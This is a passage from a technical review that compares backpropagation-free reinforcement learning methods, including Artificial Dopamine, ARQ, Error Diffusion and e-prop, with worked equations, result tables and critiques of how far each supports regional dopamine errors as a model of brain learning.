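Call the list of activities that reach a layer x. The layer uses it twice. One group of units computes the hidden activities, and a second group computes a set of "attention" values for each action a:

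hⱼ = relu(Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ)

zₐⱼ = tanh(Σᵢ vₐⱼᵢxᵢ)

Q(s, a) = Σⱼ zₐⱼhⱼ

The tanh function maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Each attention value is the weight, positive or negative, that one hidden activity gets in the Q-value of one action. In an ordinary network with one hidden layer, this weight is a fixed outgoing weight uⱼ. Here zₐⱼ changes with the input, so a single layer can represent more complicated value functions. The layer sends its hidden activities to other layers, but not its attention values or Q-values.

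A layer needs a separate set of attention units for every action. In a game with six actions, a layer with 400 hidden units has 2,400 attention units, each with its own connections to the whole input.

### One error per layer, and activity from above

To act, the agent averages the Q-values of all its layers and usually takes the action with the highest average. Sometimes it picks an action at random instead, so that it keeps exploring. After the move, each layer ℓ computes its own TD error:

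δˡ = r + γQ̂ˡ(s′, a*) − Qˡ(s, a)

Q̂ˡ is a frozen copy of that layer, updated periodically, and a* is the action that the layer's current weights rate highest in the new state. Choosing the action with the current weights and estimating its value with the frozen copy is a standard way to reduce Q-learning's tendency to overestimate action values. If the episode has ended, the target is just r.

An example with three layers, two actions, no reward on this step and γ = 0.9 shows how the errors come apart.

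| Layer | Q(left) | Q(right) | Value of next state | Error for moving right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.54 − 0.40 = +0.14 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.63 − 0.60 = +0.03 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 − 0.50 = −0.05 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.50 | | |

The agent moves right because 0.50 is the higher average, although layer 1's predictions alone would have sent it left. The first two layers then raise their predictions and the third lowers its own. If each layer were a brain region, dopamine would rise in two regions and dip in the third.

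Now suppose the same move brings a reward of 1. The errors become 1.14, 1.03 and 0.95. Every layer receives the same reward, so the errors differ only as much as the predictions do. A large unexpected reward would therefore produce almost the same signal everywhere, even in a brain that used regional errors. Small errors during ordinary behavior would better distinguish regional errors from a single shared one.

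In plain Forward-Forward, nothing the upper layers compute ever reaches the lower ones. Artificial Dopamine adds downward connections that carry activity but no errors. At time t, the input to a layer consists of the activities of the layer below at time t and those of the layer above at time t − 1:

xˡ(t) = [hˡ⁻¹(t), hˡ⁺¹(t−1)]

The lowest layer receives the state of the environment instead of input from a layer below, and the top layer receives no input from above. In a three-layer network, activity in the top layer takes two time steps to influence the bottom layer.

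Hinton had suggested a similar arrangement, but an image doesn't change, so his version had to present the same image at every time step. An agent in a game gets a new observation at each step. Guan and colleagues argue that the delay does little harm, because under a good policy the Q-values along a path stay fairly steady, and the activity that predicted the last Q-value is still useful for predicting the next. When a layer learns, it treats the input from other layers as fixed, so an upper layer gets no learning signal about which activity would help the layer below it.

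### How credit reaches a synapse

The published equations are simple enough to show exactly which signals each synapse needs. Hold the target fixed, as before, and follow the slope of half the squared error of one layer, for the action a that the agent took. The updates are

Δwⱼᵢ = αδ zₐⱼ f′ⱼ xᵢ

Δvₐⱼᵢ = αδ hⱼ(1 − zₐⱼ²) xᵢ

where f′ⱼ is 1 if hidden unit j is active and 0 if not. The attention units for the other actions don't change.

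The first line is the rule for a hidden layer with zₐⱼ in place of the outgoing weight uⱼ. Unlike uⱼ, zₐⱼ is the activity of a partner unit, which could pass it on through an ordinary connection. In the second line, the roles are reversed, and the attention unit needs the activity of its hidden partner. Every synapse in the layer can therefore compute its exact update from the layer's error, the incoming activity, and the activities of its own cell and one partner, so no stored weight has to be transported.

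Suppose two hidden units have activities 0.6 and 0.4 and attention values +0.5 and −0.5. The prediction is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so a target of 1 gives an error of 0.9. The single input is 1 and the step size is 0.1.

| | Hidden activity | Attention value | Contribution to Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, before | 0.600 | +0.500 | +0.30 |
| Pair 2, before | 0.400 | −0.500 | −0.20 |
| Pair 1, after | 0.645 | +0.530 | +0.34 |
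| Pair 2, after | 0.355 | −0.479 | −0.17 |

Both hidden units receive the same error, but their attention values have opposite signs, so one unit rises by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.045 and the other falls by the same amount. Both attention values rise because both hidden units are active. Together, these changes raise the prediction from 0.10 to 0.17. If the hidden units had learned from the shared error alone, with the attention values fixed, both would have risen by 0.09 and the prediction would have stayed at 0.10.

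Each layer still uses backpropagation, but only from its prediction to its own hidden units. The error reaches each hidden unit multiplied by that unit's effect on the prediction, which the architecture represents as the activity of a partner unit. Each hidden unit has one partner per action and must learn from the partner for the action the agent took. Partner activities, which are the attention values, must also be able to go negative, but firing rates cannot, so a pair of neurons or a baseline rate would have to represent each value.

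The programs that researchers ran are a little more complicated. The pseudocode for Artificial Dopamine in *Local Reinforcement Learning with Action-Conditioned Root Mean Squared Q-Functions* (Wu and Ren, 2025) normalizes both the hidden activities and the attention values. Normalization makes each unit's output depend on the average and spread of a group of units, so the exact update also contains that average and spread. They are the same for every unit in the group, so a broadcast could supply them, but they are additional signals besides the error.

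A larger complication affects the control tasks, in which the agent moves a simulated body and the number of possible actions is much larger. To save computation, Guan and colleagues built the table of attention values there from two smaller tables, one linking each action to k intermediate quantities and the other linking those k quantities to the hidden units, with k = 8. For 64 actions and 128 hidden units, the two tables hold 1,536 numbers in place of 8,192. In the pseudocode that Wu and Ren give, the entries of both tables are activities computed from the layer's input:

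zₐⱼ = tanh(Σₖ bₐₖcₖⱼ)

The hidden units still need only zₐⱼ. But the correct change for a synapse that drives bₐₖ is now

αδ Σⱼ hⱼ(1 − zₐⱼ²)cₖⱼ xᵢ

which contains a sum over every hidden unit in the layer. To compute it, the cell would need a signal collected from the whole layer and weighted by another set of activities. A short chain rule has come back inside the layer, and the neat rule with one partner per synapse no longer describes all of the learning.

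### Performance on fourteen tasks

Guan and colleagues tested the algorithm on 14 tasks. Five are games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games on a 10 × 10 grid. Five come from the DeepMind Control Suite, in which the agent controls the joints of simulated bodies: Walker Walk, Walker Run, Hopper Hop, Cheetah Run and Reacher Hard. The other four are classic control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The researchers avoided convolutional layers, which resemble the visual cortex more than the reward system, and chose tasks that a network can learn without them.

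The main comparisons were with algorithms that use backpropagation. Deep Q-network (DQN) is the standard form of deep Q-learning. Soft actor-critic (SAC) learns a policy for choosing actions alongside its value predictions, and TD-MPC2 also learns a model of its environment and plans with it. All were scored by average total reward per episode, usually over ten runs with different random seeds.

| Tasks | Units per layer | Compared with | Result for Artificial Dopamine |
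|---|---|---|---|
| MinAtar | 400, 200, 200 | DQN | Slightly ahead on Asterix and Freeway, level on Breakout, behind on Seaquest and Space Invaders |
| DeepMind Control | 128, 96, 96 | SAC, TD-MPC2 | Close or level on all five, learning slightly more slowly |
| Classic control | 128, 96 | Two versions of DQN | Ahead on all four, by a wide margin on Mountain Car |

The MinAtar comparison is the most careful. The DQN had three layers of 1,024, 512 and 512 units, giving it about as many parameters as Artificial Dopamine, and the two networks shared jointly tuned settings. With ten runs and some close results, it is uncertain which network is better on individual games, and in a later rerun by Wu and Ren, Artificial Dopamine beat DQN on Space Invaders. It's safer to conclude that the two perform similarly than that either wins on a particular game.

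The comparison is less direct on the control tasks because SAC and TD-MPC2 choose from a continuous range of forces, and their scores came from earlier work. Artificial Dopamine can choose only from a list, so the researchers reduced the range to a few fixed settings. They acknowledge that this slows their training but can also help an algorithm. Across the five tasks, Artificial Dopamine had a higher mean and median than SAC but scored slightly lower on a measure that leaves out the most extreme results. The ranking changes because Artificial Dopamine did especially well on one task, Hopper Hop.

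For the classic problems, the team strengthened two DQNs that had published settings. Both got the more careful Q-learning target described above, and one also got a lower learning rate and less frequent target updates because its Cart Pole results varied too much from run to run. Artificial Dopamine still learned more steadily and reached the maximum score on Cart Pole more consistently. These problems are small, so the results are only weak evidence that many layers are cooperating.

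### Taking the network apart

The scores alone don't show whether the layers help one another, since the lowest layer might do most of the learning. Guan and colleagues ran the agent with a single layer and found that it did worse on every MinAtar game and failed on Seaquest and Asterix, the two most complex. Widening that layer from 400 to 600 or 800 units didn't noticeably improve results on those two games, and wider single layers brought no clear gain on the control tasks either. So the advantage of three layers does not come merely from having more units.

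They also kept all three layers but removed the downward connections. Performance fell moderately in most games, and the results varied more from run to run. In Seaquest and Asterix, performance collapsed. In Seaquest, the learning curve of the three-layer agent without downward connections overlapped that of the single-layer agent, so the extra layers helped there only when activity could also flow down.

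In Seaquest, the player controls a submarine that must surface regularly, with a rescued diver on board, to refill its oxygen. Attacking enemies brings reward sooner, but running out of oxygen ends the game. Agents without downward connections surfaced at random or without a diver. The full agent learned to manage its oxygen, often giving up immediate reward to do so. In some runs it became extremely cautious and survived for more than 1,500 steps per episode over several thousand episodes before changing strategy, while DQN's average stayed under 800. However, DQN still scored higher on this game.

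Guan and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that activity sent down from higher layers can partly replace errors sent down from them. Memory could also explain the results, because the downward connections let the network keep information from the previous time step, which the plain feed-forward DQN can't do. Deciding when to surface may depend on such a memory. Removing the connections removes both the memory and the information from higher layers. Giving each layer its own previous activity, with no connection from above, would help to separate the two.

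A further control would be to train the same architecture with backpropagation between the layers. The reported ablations change the network's connections and size but not its training method, so the match with DQN might reflect a good architecture making up for a weaker learning signal. Clark and colleagues ran this control for their error-vector broadcast.

The clearest evidence that higher layers build on lower ones comes from image classification. The team gave each layer one set of attention units per class, switched to the standard error measure for classification, and trained networks of four layers. Each layer makes its own prediction, so its accuracy can be measured separately. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent.

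| Units per layer | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 47.15 | 52.34 | 53.94 | 55.01 |
| 1,000 | 47.50 | 53.58 | 54.96 | 55.88 |
| 2,000 | 48.41 | 54.40 | 56.10 | 57.25 |

Making the layers four times as wide raises the first layer's accuracy by just over one point. Accuracy rises by eight or nine points from the first layer to the fourth, so the upper layers do extract something useful from the activity below them, even though it wasn't trained to help them. Most of the gain comes at the second layer, and each later one adds less. On the handwritten digits, the fourth layer of the widest network reached 98.74%, but the first had already reached 98.34%, so depth could add little. The final accuracies on both datasets are in line with those of the original Forward-Forward. These networks learned from labels, and each layer received a separate error for each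 of the ten classes, so the experiment tests local training but not whether one TD error per layer carries enough information.

In a final variant, each layer predicted ten Q-values per action instead of one, corresponding to ten levels of the range of possible outcomes. The optimistic predictions respond more strongly to positive errors and the pessimistic ones to negative errors, so together they come to describe the whole distribution of future reward. A theory that individual dopamine neurons differ in the same way motivated this design. On the control tasks, this version performed about as well as the original, though slightly worse on Hopper Hop. It needs more computation, and each layer's error becomes a vector with one component per level. The experiment shows that layer-by-layer learning can work with a vector error, but it provides no evidence that the extra components improve credit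 assignment.

### Is the error sufficient?

Guan and colleagues conclude that distributed errors, one for each layer, "may be sufficient to learn surprisingly complex RL [reinforcement learning] tasks", and elsewhere they write of distributed errors "alone". The experiments support a narrower claim, that an agent can learn these tasks without sending errors between layers, provided that each layer has its own error, each hidden unit has access to the activity of its partners, and activity flows down as well as up. The experiments did not test a single dopamine signal for the whole network, or a layer whose units receive only their layer's shared error.

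The training procedure is also far from anything an animal does. In the MinAtar experiments, a replay buffer stored up to 5 million past steps, and each update drew 512 short sequences from it at random. If the reported training frequency of 4 means one update for every four steps of play, as is usual, the agent learned from each experience about 128 times on average. Frozen copies of all the layers supplied the targets. The program also limited the size of each update, which requires adding up the changes proposed for many weights. For the classic control tasks, the team used Adam, an optimizer that sets the size of each weight's change using running averages of its recent gradients and their squares. A synapse would need extra memory to store these averages.

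None of these aids carries an error from one layer to another, and the DQN used replay and frozen copies too, so they don't weaken the finding that agents can learn without backpropagation between layers. But they matter for whether the brain could learn this way, because TD learning with neural networks is often unstable without them, and the experiments don't show whether regional errors would still be enough if the agent learned from each experience once, as it happened.

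Replay also hides a timing problem. The error for an action is available only after the next state arrives, when the units' activities have already changed. The program restores the old activities by running the stored states through the network again, but a synapse would need an eligibility trace. Under the update rule, the trace for a hidden unit must hold the product of the incoming activity and the activity of the partner for the chosen action, at a moment when the unit itself was active. A trace of only the activity on the two sides of the synapse would lose the partner's sign, which is needed to assign credit.

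The number of actions limits the method more directly. The attention part of each layer grows in proportion to the number of actions, which grows exponentially with the number of joints in the body. If each joint can only push fully one way or the other, six joints allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations and twenty allow more than a million. The attention trick with k = 8 slows the growth of the attention part but doesn't stop it. Guan and colleagues chose their control tasks partly for their small action spaces, and they state that the algorithm cannot yet handle the suite's largest bodies, Humanoid and Dog.

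The algorithm also matches the anatomy only loosely. Neurons in the nucleus accumbens don't form clear layers, they send signals asynchronously, and their connections can form loops. Guan and colleagues took the stack of layers from deep learning and did not intend it as a model of the circuit. They also say that the attention mechanism, which stands in for the complex responses of real neurons, doesn't correspond to any known structure. But the attention mechanism assigns credit inside a layer, so if nothing in the accumbens does the same, the algorithm does not explain how a shared dopamine signal could train the cells within one region.

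The algorithm also relies on the standard view that accumbens neurons encode Q-values, for which the evidence is mixed. Guan and colleagues cite work suggesting that dopamine follows the value of the action an animal takes next, rather than the best one available, and other work in which dopamine trains a policy directly. In some studies, the dorsal striatum encodes action values and the ventral striatum, which includes the accumbens, encodes state values. This last arrangement would simplify the algorithm, because a region that predicts only state values needs just one attention value for each hidden unit, however many actions there are. Another region would then have to choose the action.

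## Simulated agents: other methods that avoid backpropagation between layers

In Artificial Dopamine, a hidden unit learns from its own layer's TD error and the activity of a partner unit. Other methods also stop errors from passing between layers, but they differ in what each hidden unit receives. ARQ, a closely related method, needs a more elaborate signal inside each layer. Error Diffusion sends the same error to every hidden unit of a value network. Another method trains its hidden layers without any error from the task. To use an agent's score as evidence about dopamine, we need to know which of these signals its hidden units learned from.

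### ARQ: the spread of a layer's outputs as its Q-value

ARQ (action-conditioned root mean squared Q-function) keeps Artificial Dopamine's downward connections and separate TD error for each layer, but changes how a layer computes its Q-value. Wu and Ren noticed that Forward-Forward's goodness and a Q-value both indicate how desirable an input is, so they built the Q-value from a goodness-like measure of the layer's activity.

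Instead of giving each action its own attention units, ARQ makes the candidate action part of the input, and the layer runs once for every action the agent could take. The number of output units, n, then no longer depends on the number of actions, and Wu and Ren set it equal to the number of hidden units. Output unit i computes yᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼhⱼ, where the z's are attention values as before, and the Q-value is the standard deviation of the outputs:

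Q(s, a) = √[(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here ȳ is the mean output. A standard deviation cannot be negative, so ARQ in this form cannot predict that an action will bring more punishment than reward.

Each layer still has a single TD error, δ. But following the slope of the squared error back to hidden unit j gives

Δwⱼₘ = αδ [Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)zᵢⱼ / (nQ)] f′ⱼ xₘ

where xₘ is the activity arriving at the synapse. In Artificial Dopamine, the single attention value zₐⱼ stands in place of the brackets. In ARQ, the hidden unit needs a sum over every output unit in the layer, and in the first layer of the game-playing network there are 400 of them.

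Suppose three output units have activities of 1, 2 and 6. Their mean is 3 and Q is about 2.16. To raise Q, the outputs must spread further apart, so the first two should fall and the third should rise. Suppose also that a hidden unit has attention values of 0.5, 0 and 0.2 for the three outputs. More activity in this unit would raise the third output, which increases Q, but it would raise the first output even more, which reduces Q. The bracket comes to (−2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.2) / (3 × 2.16), or about −0.06, so after a positive TD error the unit should become slightly less active, whereas a signal from the third output alone would make it more active.

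ARQ gets this sum from ordinary backpropagation inside the layer. It therefore supports the idea that regions can learn without one another's errors, but it makes credit assignment within a region harder to explain than Artificial Dopamine does.

Wu and Ren used the same two benchmarks as Guan and colleagues and reran Artificial Dopamine for comparison. The scores below are average total rewards per episode at the end of training, over five runs.

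| MinAtar game | DQN | Artificial Dopamine | ARQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 55.9 | 57.1 | 60.7 |
| Breakout | 27.1 | 63.8 | 87.8 |
| Space Invaders | 188.0 | 363.5 | 545.0 |
| Seaquest | 38.0 | 27.8 | 96.5 |
| Asterix | 13.6 | 22.0 | 35.3 |

| Control task | TD-MPC2 | SAC | Artificial Dopamine | ARQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | 958.8 | 980.4 | 975.3 | 976.3 |
| Walker Run | 834.1 | 895.0 | 762.5 | 771.2 |
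| Hopper Hop | 348.6 | 319.5 | 471.0 | 516.2 |
| Cheetah Run | 808.5 | 917.4 | 831.6 | 880.6 |
| Reacher Hard | 934.8 | 980.0 | 955.9 | 973.7 |

ARQ had the highest score in every MinAtar game. On the five control tasks, it beat TD-MPC2 on four but SAC only on Hopper Hop, so Wu and Ren's claim that it beats backpropagation-based methods on most of these tasks holds for TD-MPC2 but not for SAC.

Most of ARQ's advantage over Artificial Dopamine depends on the action input. On Breakout, ARQ scored about 85 with it and about 55 without it, which is below Artificial Dopamine's score. Feeding the action into Artificial Dopamine helped only slightly. Using the standard deviation matters less, since a version that averaged the outputs instead scored 79.8 on Breakout, within the margin of error. When Wu and Ren compared networks with equal numbers of parameters on Breakout, ARQ scored 86 and Artificial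 Dopamine 64 at the standard size, but the two scored about the same at half that size. This test had only two runs per network.

### The reruns of Artificial Dopamine and DQN

Wu and Ren's figures for the older methods do not match the 2024 results. Guan and colleagues found that DQN matched Artificial Dopamine on Breakout and beat it on Space Invaders and Seaquest. In Wu and Ren's reruns, Artificial Dopamine scored more than twice as much as DQN on Breakout and almost twice as much on Space Invaders. DQN was ahead only on Seaquest, where the 95% confidence intervals overlap.

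The code is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Wu and Ren followed the 2024 implementation of DQN and thank Jonas Guan for helping them reproduce Artificial Dopamine. But their settings differed. In 2024, Guan and colleagues raised the learning rate to 0.0001 over the first 500,000 steps and then gradually lowered it to 0.00003, a schedule they had tuned for both networks together. Wu and Ren kept it at 0.0001 throughout, which may have hurt DQN more than Artificial Dopamine. They also appear to have fed the game input directly to the upper layers of Artificial Dopamine, which Guan and colleagues did only in the control tasks. Wu and Ren used a smaller replay buffer and five runs per game instead of ten. Nobody has changed these settings one at a time, so the cause remains unknown.

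The disagreement is as large as many of the differences between methods that these papers report. ARQ's lead over Artificial Dopamine is fairly trustworthy, because both ran in the same setup with nearly the same architecture. Its lead over DQN is less trustworthy. As with Artificial Dopamine, there is no comparison with the same architecture trained by backpropagation through all its layers. Wu and Ren suggest that averaging the predictions of several layers makes them less noisy, but a network trained by backpropagation could also average its layers' predictions.

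### Error Diffusion: one error for a whole value network

ARQ still gives each layer its own error, whereas Error Diffusion, a learning rule from 2000, sends the network's output error directly to the hidden units. Yamada, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) at Sakana AI adapted it to reinforcement learning in *Diffusing Blame*.

The rule relies on sign constraints, like the all-positive networks of Clark and colleagues. Each layer has a positive stream of units, p, and a negative stream, n. Units excite the next layer's units in their own stream and inhibit those in the other:

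pˡ = f(Wₚₚpˡ⁻¹ − Wₙₚnˡ⁻¹ + bₚ)

nˡ = f(Wₙₙnˡ⁻¹ − Wₚₙpˡ⁻¹ + bₙ)

All the weights W are zero or positive, and the b's are adjustable constants. The network's prediction is the final positive activity minus the final negative activity. More activity in a positive unit excites units that raise the prediction and inhibits units that lower it, so it can only raise the prediction, while more activity in a negative unit can only lower it. Every unit can therefore learn from the same error without using its outgoing weights, and the sign applied to that error depends only on the type of connection.

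Yamada and colleagues present this design as obeying Dale's principle, the rule that a neuron's synapses are either all excitatory or all inhibitory. Their equations don't quite follow it, because every unit excites one stream and inhibits the other. In a real circuit, inhibitory cells between the streams could solve this.

They combined the rule with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that trains a policy network to choose actions and a value network to predict future reward. The prediction is used to estimate whether an action turned out better than expected. The value network has one output, and all its hidden units receive the same error. The policy network has several outputs, so its error is a vector, and each hidden unit receives the error of just one output. With eight outputs, for example, units 1, 9 and 17 receive the same error.

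The tests used Craftax, an open-ended exploration game, and three simulated bodies that have to learn to run or walk. The scores are averages over five runs, with standard deviations where Yamada and colleagues report them.

| Task | Error Diffusion | Without sign constraints | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,494 ± 691 | 3,498 ± 1,703 | 3,520 ± 485 |
| Ant | 6,891 ± 835 | 7,616 ± 2,031 | 6,740 ± 1,781 |
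| Humanoid | 6,670 ± 2,592 | 9,804 ± 1,144 | 8,478 ± 3,252 |
| Craftax | 20.9 ± 2.9 | 23.0 | 27.0 |

Direct feedback alignment scored 5,581 on HalfCheetah, about the same as Error Diffusion, and the two were also level on Ant. On Craftax it scored 19.8, the lowest of all. Yamada and colleagues give two Craftax scores for Error Diffusion, 20.9 and 23.0. The table lists 23.0 for the version without sign constraints, which fits their statistical comparisons.

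Error Diffusion clearly beat backpropagation on HalfCheetah, matched it on Ant and did worse on the other two tasks, although the Humanoid scores vary too much across five runs to be sure which method is better there. Error Diffusion also had the advantage of a larger network, because its two streams need about four times as many weights as an ordinary network of the same width. Yamada and colleagues suspect that its error signals are too coarse for a game like Craftax.

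The value network comes closer than anything in Artificial Dopamine to the classic picture of dopamine as a single broadcast. But it is weak evidence that such a broadcast can train hidden layers. The top layer may have done most of the learning, and Yamada and colleagues did not test a value network with frozen hidden layers. PPO can also learn a good policy from mediocre value predictions, because the predictions mainly reduce the noise in its updates. And the sign constraints, which are the reason to expect a broadcast to work, don't seem essential, since the version without them had higher average scores on three of the four tasks.

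### Training hidden layers without any error

The method in *Local Pairwise Distance Matching for Backpropagation-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Tanneberg, 2025) is a useful test of how much an agent's success depends on getting errors to its hidden layers at all. Only the output layer learns from reward. Each hidden layer learns to keep similar situations similar and different ones different.

The computer takes a batch of the agent's observations, measures the distance between every pair, and divides each distance by the largest. For three observations, distances of 2, 4 and 4 would become 0.5, 1 and 1. The hidden layer then adjusts its weights until its responses to the observations have roughly the same relative distances. In the basic version, the task's reward does not affect this process. A "guided" version increases the target distances for observations with low predicted value, which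 gives the hidden layers some information about reward but still no error of their own.

Tanneberg combined both versions with PPO and with two forms of REINFORCE on eight tasks, with 20 runs of each. In 38 of the 48 comparisons, the best average score was at least as high as that of the same algorithm with backpropagation, and in another eight it was at most 2% lower. The largest shortfall was 8%. With PPO, the basic version scored 980 on Hopper, a one-legged robot, compared with 814 for backpropagation, and 741 compared with 518 on Walker2d, a two-legged one. On HalfCheetah it scored lower, at 1,851 compared with 2,021. Results also varied less between runs in 33 comparisons. The PPO implementation lacked the usual refinements, so it was easier to beat than a well-tuned one would be.

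Tanneberg reports that frozen random hidden layers did not work as well, so training them with the distance rule did help. The networks had only two hidden layers, and he does not know whether the method would work in deeper ones. The method is also an unlikely model of the brain, since a layer would have to compare its responses from many separate moments at once.

A network can therefore match backpropagation on small control tasks even when its hidden layers receive no errors. So when an agent does well on such tasks with shared or regional errors, those errors may have contributed little to its performance. Guan and colleagues' tests on Seaquest and Asterix are more informative, because single-layer agents failed on those games.

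### The same error delivered in different ways

*Controlling the Humanoid Robot H1-2 With a Simulated Biologically Plausible Network* (Atwi, Roux and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of shared and individual errors. Its network has 512 model neurons that communicate in brief pulses, or spikes, with connections based on those in laboratory cultures of brain cells. The network controls the 12 joints that a full-size humanoid robot needs to walk.

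The network learned by imitating an expert controller that had been trained with reinforcement learning. The expert supplied the correct command for every joint at every step, so 12 errors were always available. The learning rules all used the same network and errors, and differed only in how the errors changed the connections between neurons.

The three-factor rule combined the 12 errors into a single number and broadcast it to every synapse. The number was positive when the total error was smaller than its recent average. Each synapse had an eligibility trace that depended on which of its two neurons had fired first. Each weight changed by the product of its synapse's trace and the broadcast number.

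E-prop, short for eligibility propagation, also uses traces, but each neuron receives its own signal:

Lⱼ = Σₖ errₖ Wₖⱼ

errₖ is the error of output k and Wₖⱼ is the strength of neuron j's connection to that output. The rule ignores any effect the neuron has on the outputs by way of other neurons. Backpropagation through time includes those effects by running the whole episode backward, so it gives the exact gradient apart from a smooth approximation for the spikes. As a baseline, Atwi and colleagues also left the internal connections fixed and trained only the output weights.

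Survival in the table is the share of a 10-second simulated episode that the robot completed before falling.

| Rule | Signal to each neuron | Survival | Imitation error | Mean firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-factor rule | One number for the whole network | 11.2% | 0.724 | 158 per second |
| Fixed connections | None | 43.7% | 0.112 | 10.8 per second |
| E-prop | Its own weighted sum of the errors | 100% | 0.063 | 10.0 per second |
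| Backpropagation through time | Its full effect on the errors | 98.0% | 0.065 | 10.9 per second |

The three-factor rule did much worse than leaving the connections unchanged. E-prop did as well as backpropagation, and it changed the internal weights in almost the same direction as backpropagation did (a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction). Atwi and colleagues conclude that what matters is whether the feedback is specific to each neuron.

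The result is good evidence against this three-factor rule, but not against every use of a shared signal. Node perturbation also broadcasts a single number, but its updates follow the gradient on average, which isn't guaranteed for a rule that uses a trace of which neuron fired first. The firing rate also climbed to 63% of the maximum, so part of the problem may have been an instability that limiting activity would have prevented.

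E-prop's success depends on weight transport, because the signal each neuron receives uses Wₖⱼ, the strength of that neuron's outgoing connection. Atwi and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no way for a real culture to deliver such a signal. They also note that an error at every step makes the task easier than learning from occasional, delayed rewards.

In simulation, e-prop kept the robot upright but missed the commanded velocity by 0.71 meters per second on average, when the commands averaged 0.77. The real robot walked for 3 to 9 seconds before falling in every trial. The network trained with backpropagation did no better on the real robot, so Atwi and colleagues blame the training setup, which did not vary the simulated physics.

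### What artificial agents could gain

There are also engineering reasons to avoid backpropagation. One is update locking, which means that a layer cannot change its weights until an error has come back through all the layers above it. In a ten-layer network, each layer might take a millisecond to compute its activity and another to pass the error back. The bottom layer would then finish its computation after one millisecond but have to store the result for 18 more until its error arrived.

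Direct feedback alignment and Error Diffusion shorten the wait by letting all the layers update at the same time once the top layer has an error. Artificial Dopamine and ARQ give each layer its own error, so a layer does not have to wait for the layers above. Different processors could then train different layers in parallel, without keeping every layer's activity in memory for a backward pass. TD learning still has to wait for the next state, but an agent that learns from a replay buffer already has it.

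Local rules might also suit low-power hardware. Guan and colleagues point to neuromorphic chips, which are modeled on the brain and save energy by storing data near where they process it. Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, cite optical processors that carry out direct feedback alignment by scattering light, and do so faster and with less energy than conventional hardware running backpropagation. Yamada and colleagues add that the strengths of many analog and optical components cannot be negative, which fits Error Diffusion's weights.

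The computational benefits of these methods are mostly hypothetical so far. Guan and colleagues ran Artificial Dopamine on ordinary graphics processors and did not try to make it efficient. Tanneberg's method took about 1.5 times as long per iteration as backpropagation, because comparing all pairs of observations takes a lot of computation. ARQ has to run once for every possible action.

In *Is Backpropagation Optimal?*, Zhang, Tang and Koyejo (2026) study synthetic gradients, which are errors that units predict from local information instead of waiting for the real ones. They argue that backpropagation resembles learning only from final outcomes, whereas synthetic gradients resemble TD learning, with layers in place of time steps. They prove that ideal synthetic gradients estimate the true gradient more accurately than backpropagation does if the feedback is uncertain (for example, because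 rewards are noisy) and each unit's inputs contain everything in the earlier layers that would help to predict its error. If the inputs meet this condition but the feedback is certain, backpropagation is at least as accurate as any alternative that is right on average.

Zhang and colleagues then tested learned synthetic gradients, mixed with backpropagated ones, on two maze tasks, using a network of 128 neurons that each had connections to six others. With only a few trials per update, the network learned faster than it did with plain backpropagation. They describe the experiments as a proof of concept. The method gives every neuron its own error, unlike dopamine on the classic view.

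### Larger tests

These results don't establish how well regional TD errors would work at scale. Artificial Dopamine and ARQ learned games from 10 × 10 grids, while full Atari frames are 210 × 160 pixels. Their action sets were also small, and because ARQ evaluates actions one by one, it would work poorly for bodies with many joints. Error Diffusion avoids this problem by using a policy network that outputs movements directly, and it learned to control a humanoid body.

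The larger tests from 2025 and 2026 come from outside TD learning. Lin and colleagues trained a 32-layer image network on CIFAR-10 in separately updated parts. Their method gives each part a small extra network that learns to imitate the layers above, and uses it to work out how the output error should change that part. With 16 parts, this method reached 81.5% accuracy, compared with 60.6% for direct feedback alignment and 92.2% for backpropagation. Their method and direct feedback alignment both did better with only four parts, reaching 85.4% and 72.7%.

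Local learning has also been tested on language models. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) concerns networks divided into blocks, each with its own prediction and error. Activity passes from one block to the next, but errors do not, much as in Artificial Dopamine. It cites a 2021 experiment with small language models, most with about 6 million parameters, in which this kind of training could not match backpropagation's final accuracy on the same number of examples. *SOLO* (2026) applies local learning to pretraining models with billions of parameters. In both, the errors come from predicting text, so the learner gets a detailed correction at every word instead of a single number about reward.

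The largest test of learning from a single number uses evolution strategies, a method close to the weight perturbation described earlier. It makes many copies of a model with small random changes to the weights, scores each copy, and moves the model toward the changes that scored well. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used it to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of parameters. It outperformed standard reinforcement learning algorithms in several respects, including tolerance of delayed rewards. A single score can therefore guide changes to billions of weights. But these models had already learned most of their abilities through backpropagation, and each update requires testing many altered copies of the whole model, which a brain cannot do.

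## Circuit models: the striatum and the insect brain

Circuit models are used to study what dopamine could teach a network whose wiring anatomists have described, whereas designers of simulated agents can choose whatever wiring helps learning. To address the credit problem, one model of the mammalian striatum delivers a different dopamine signal to each cell, while another keeps a single shared signal and changes which cells are active when it arrives. In the fruit fly, dopamine neurons already divide their target into regions.

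### Mixing several errors by diffusion

In most models of the basal ganglia, the animal picks from a short list of actions, each with its own group of striatal cells, so one dopamine signal can strengthen or weaken whichever group was active. But a mouse reaching for a food pellet can miss by a different amount in each of three directions. Wärnberg and Kumar (2023), in *Feasibility of dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal ganglia*, asked whether dopamine could deliver a vector-valued error, with one component for each dimension of the movement. This looks unlikely from the anatomy, because the axon of a single dopamine neuron can cover up to 5% of the striatum, and dopamine from different neurons mixes as it diffuses.

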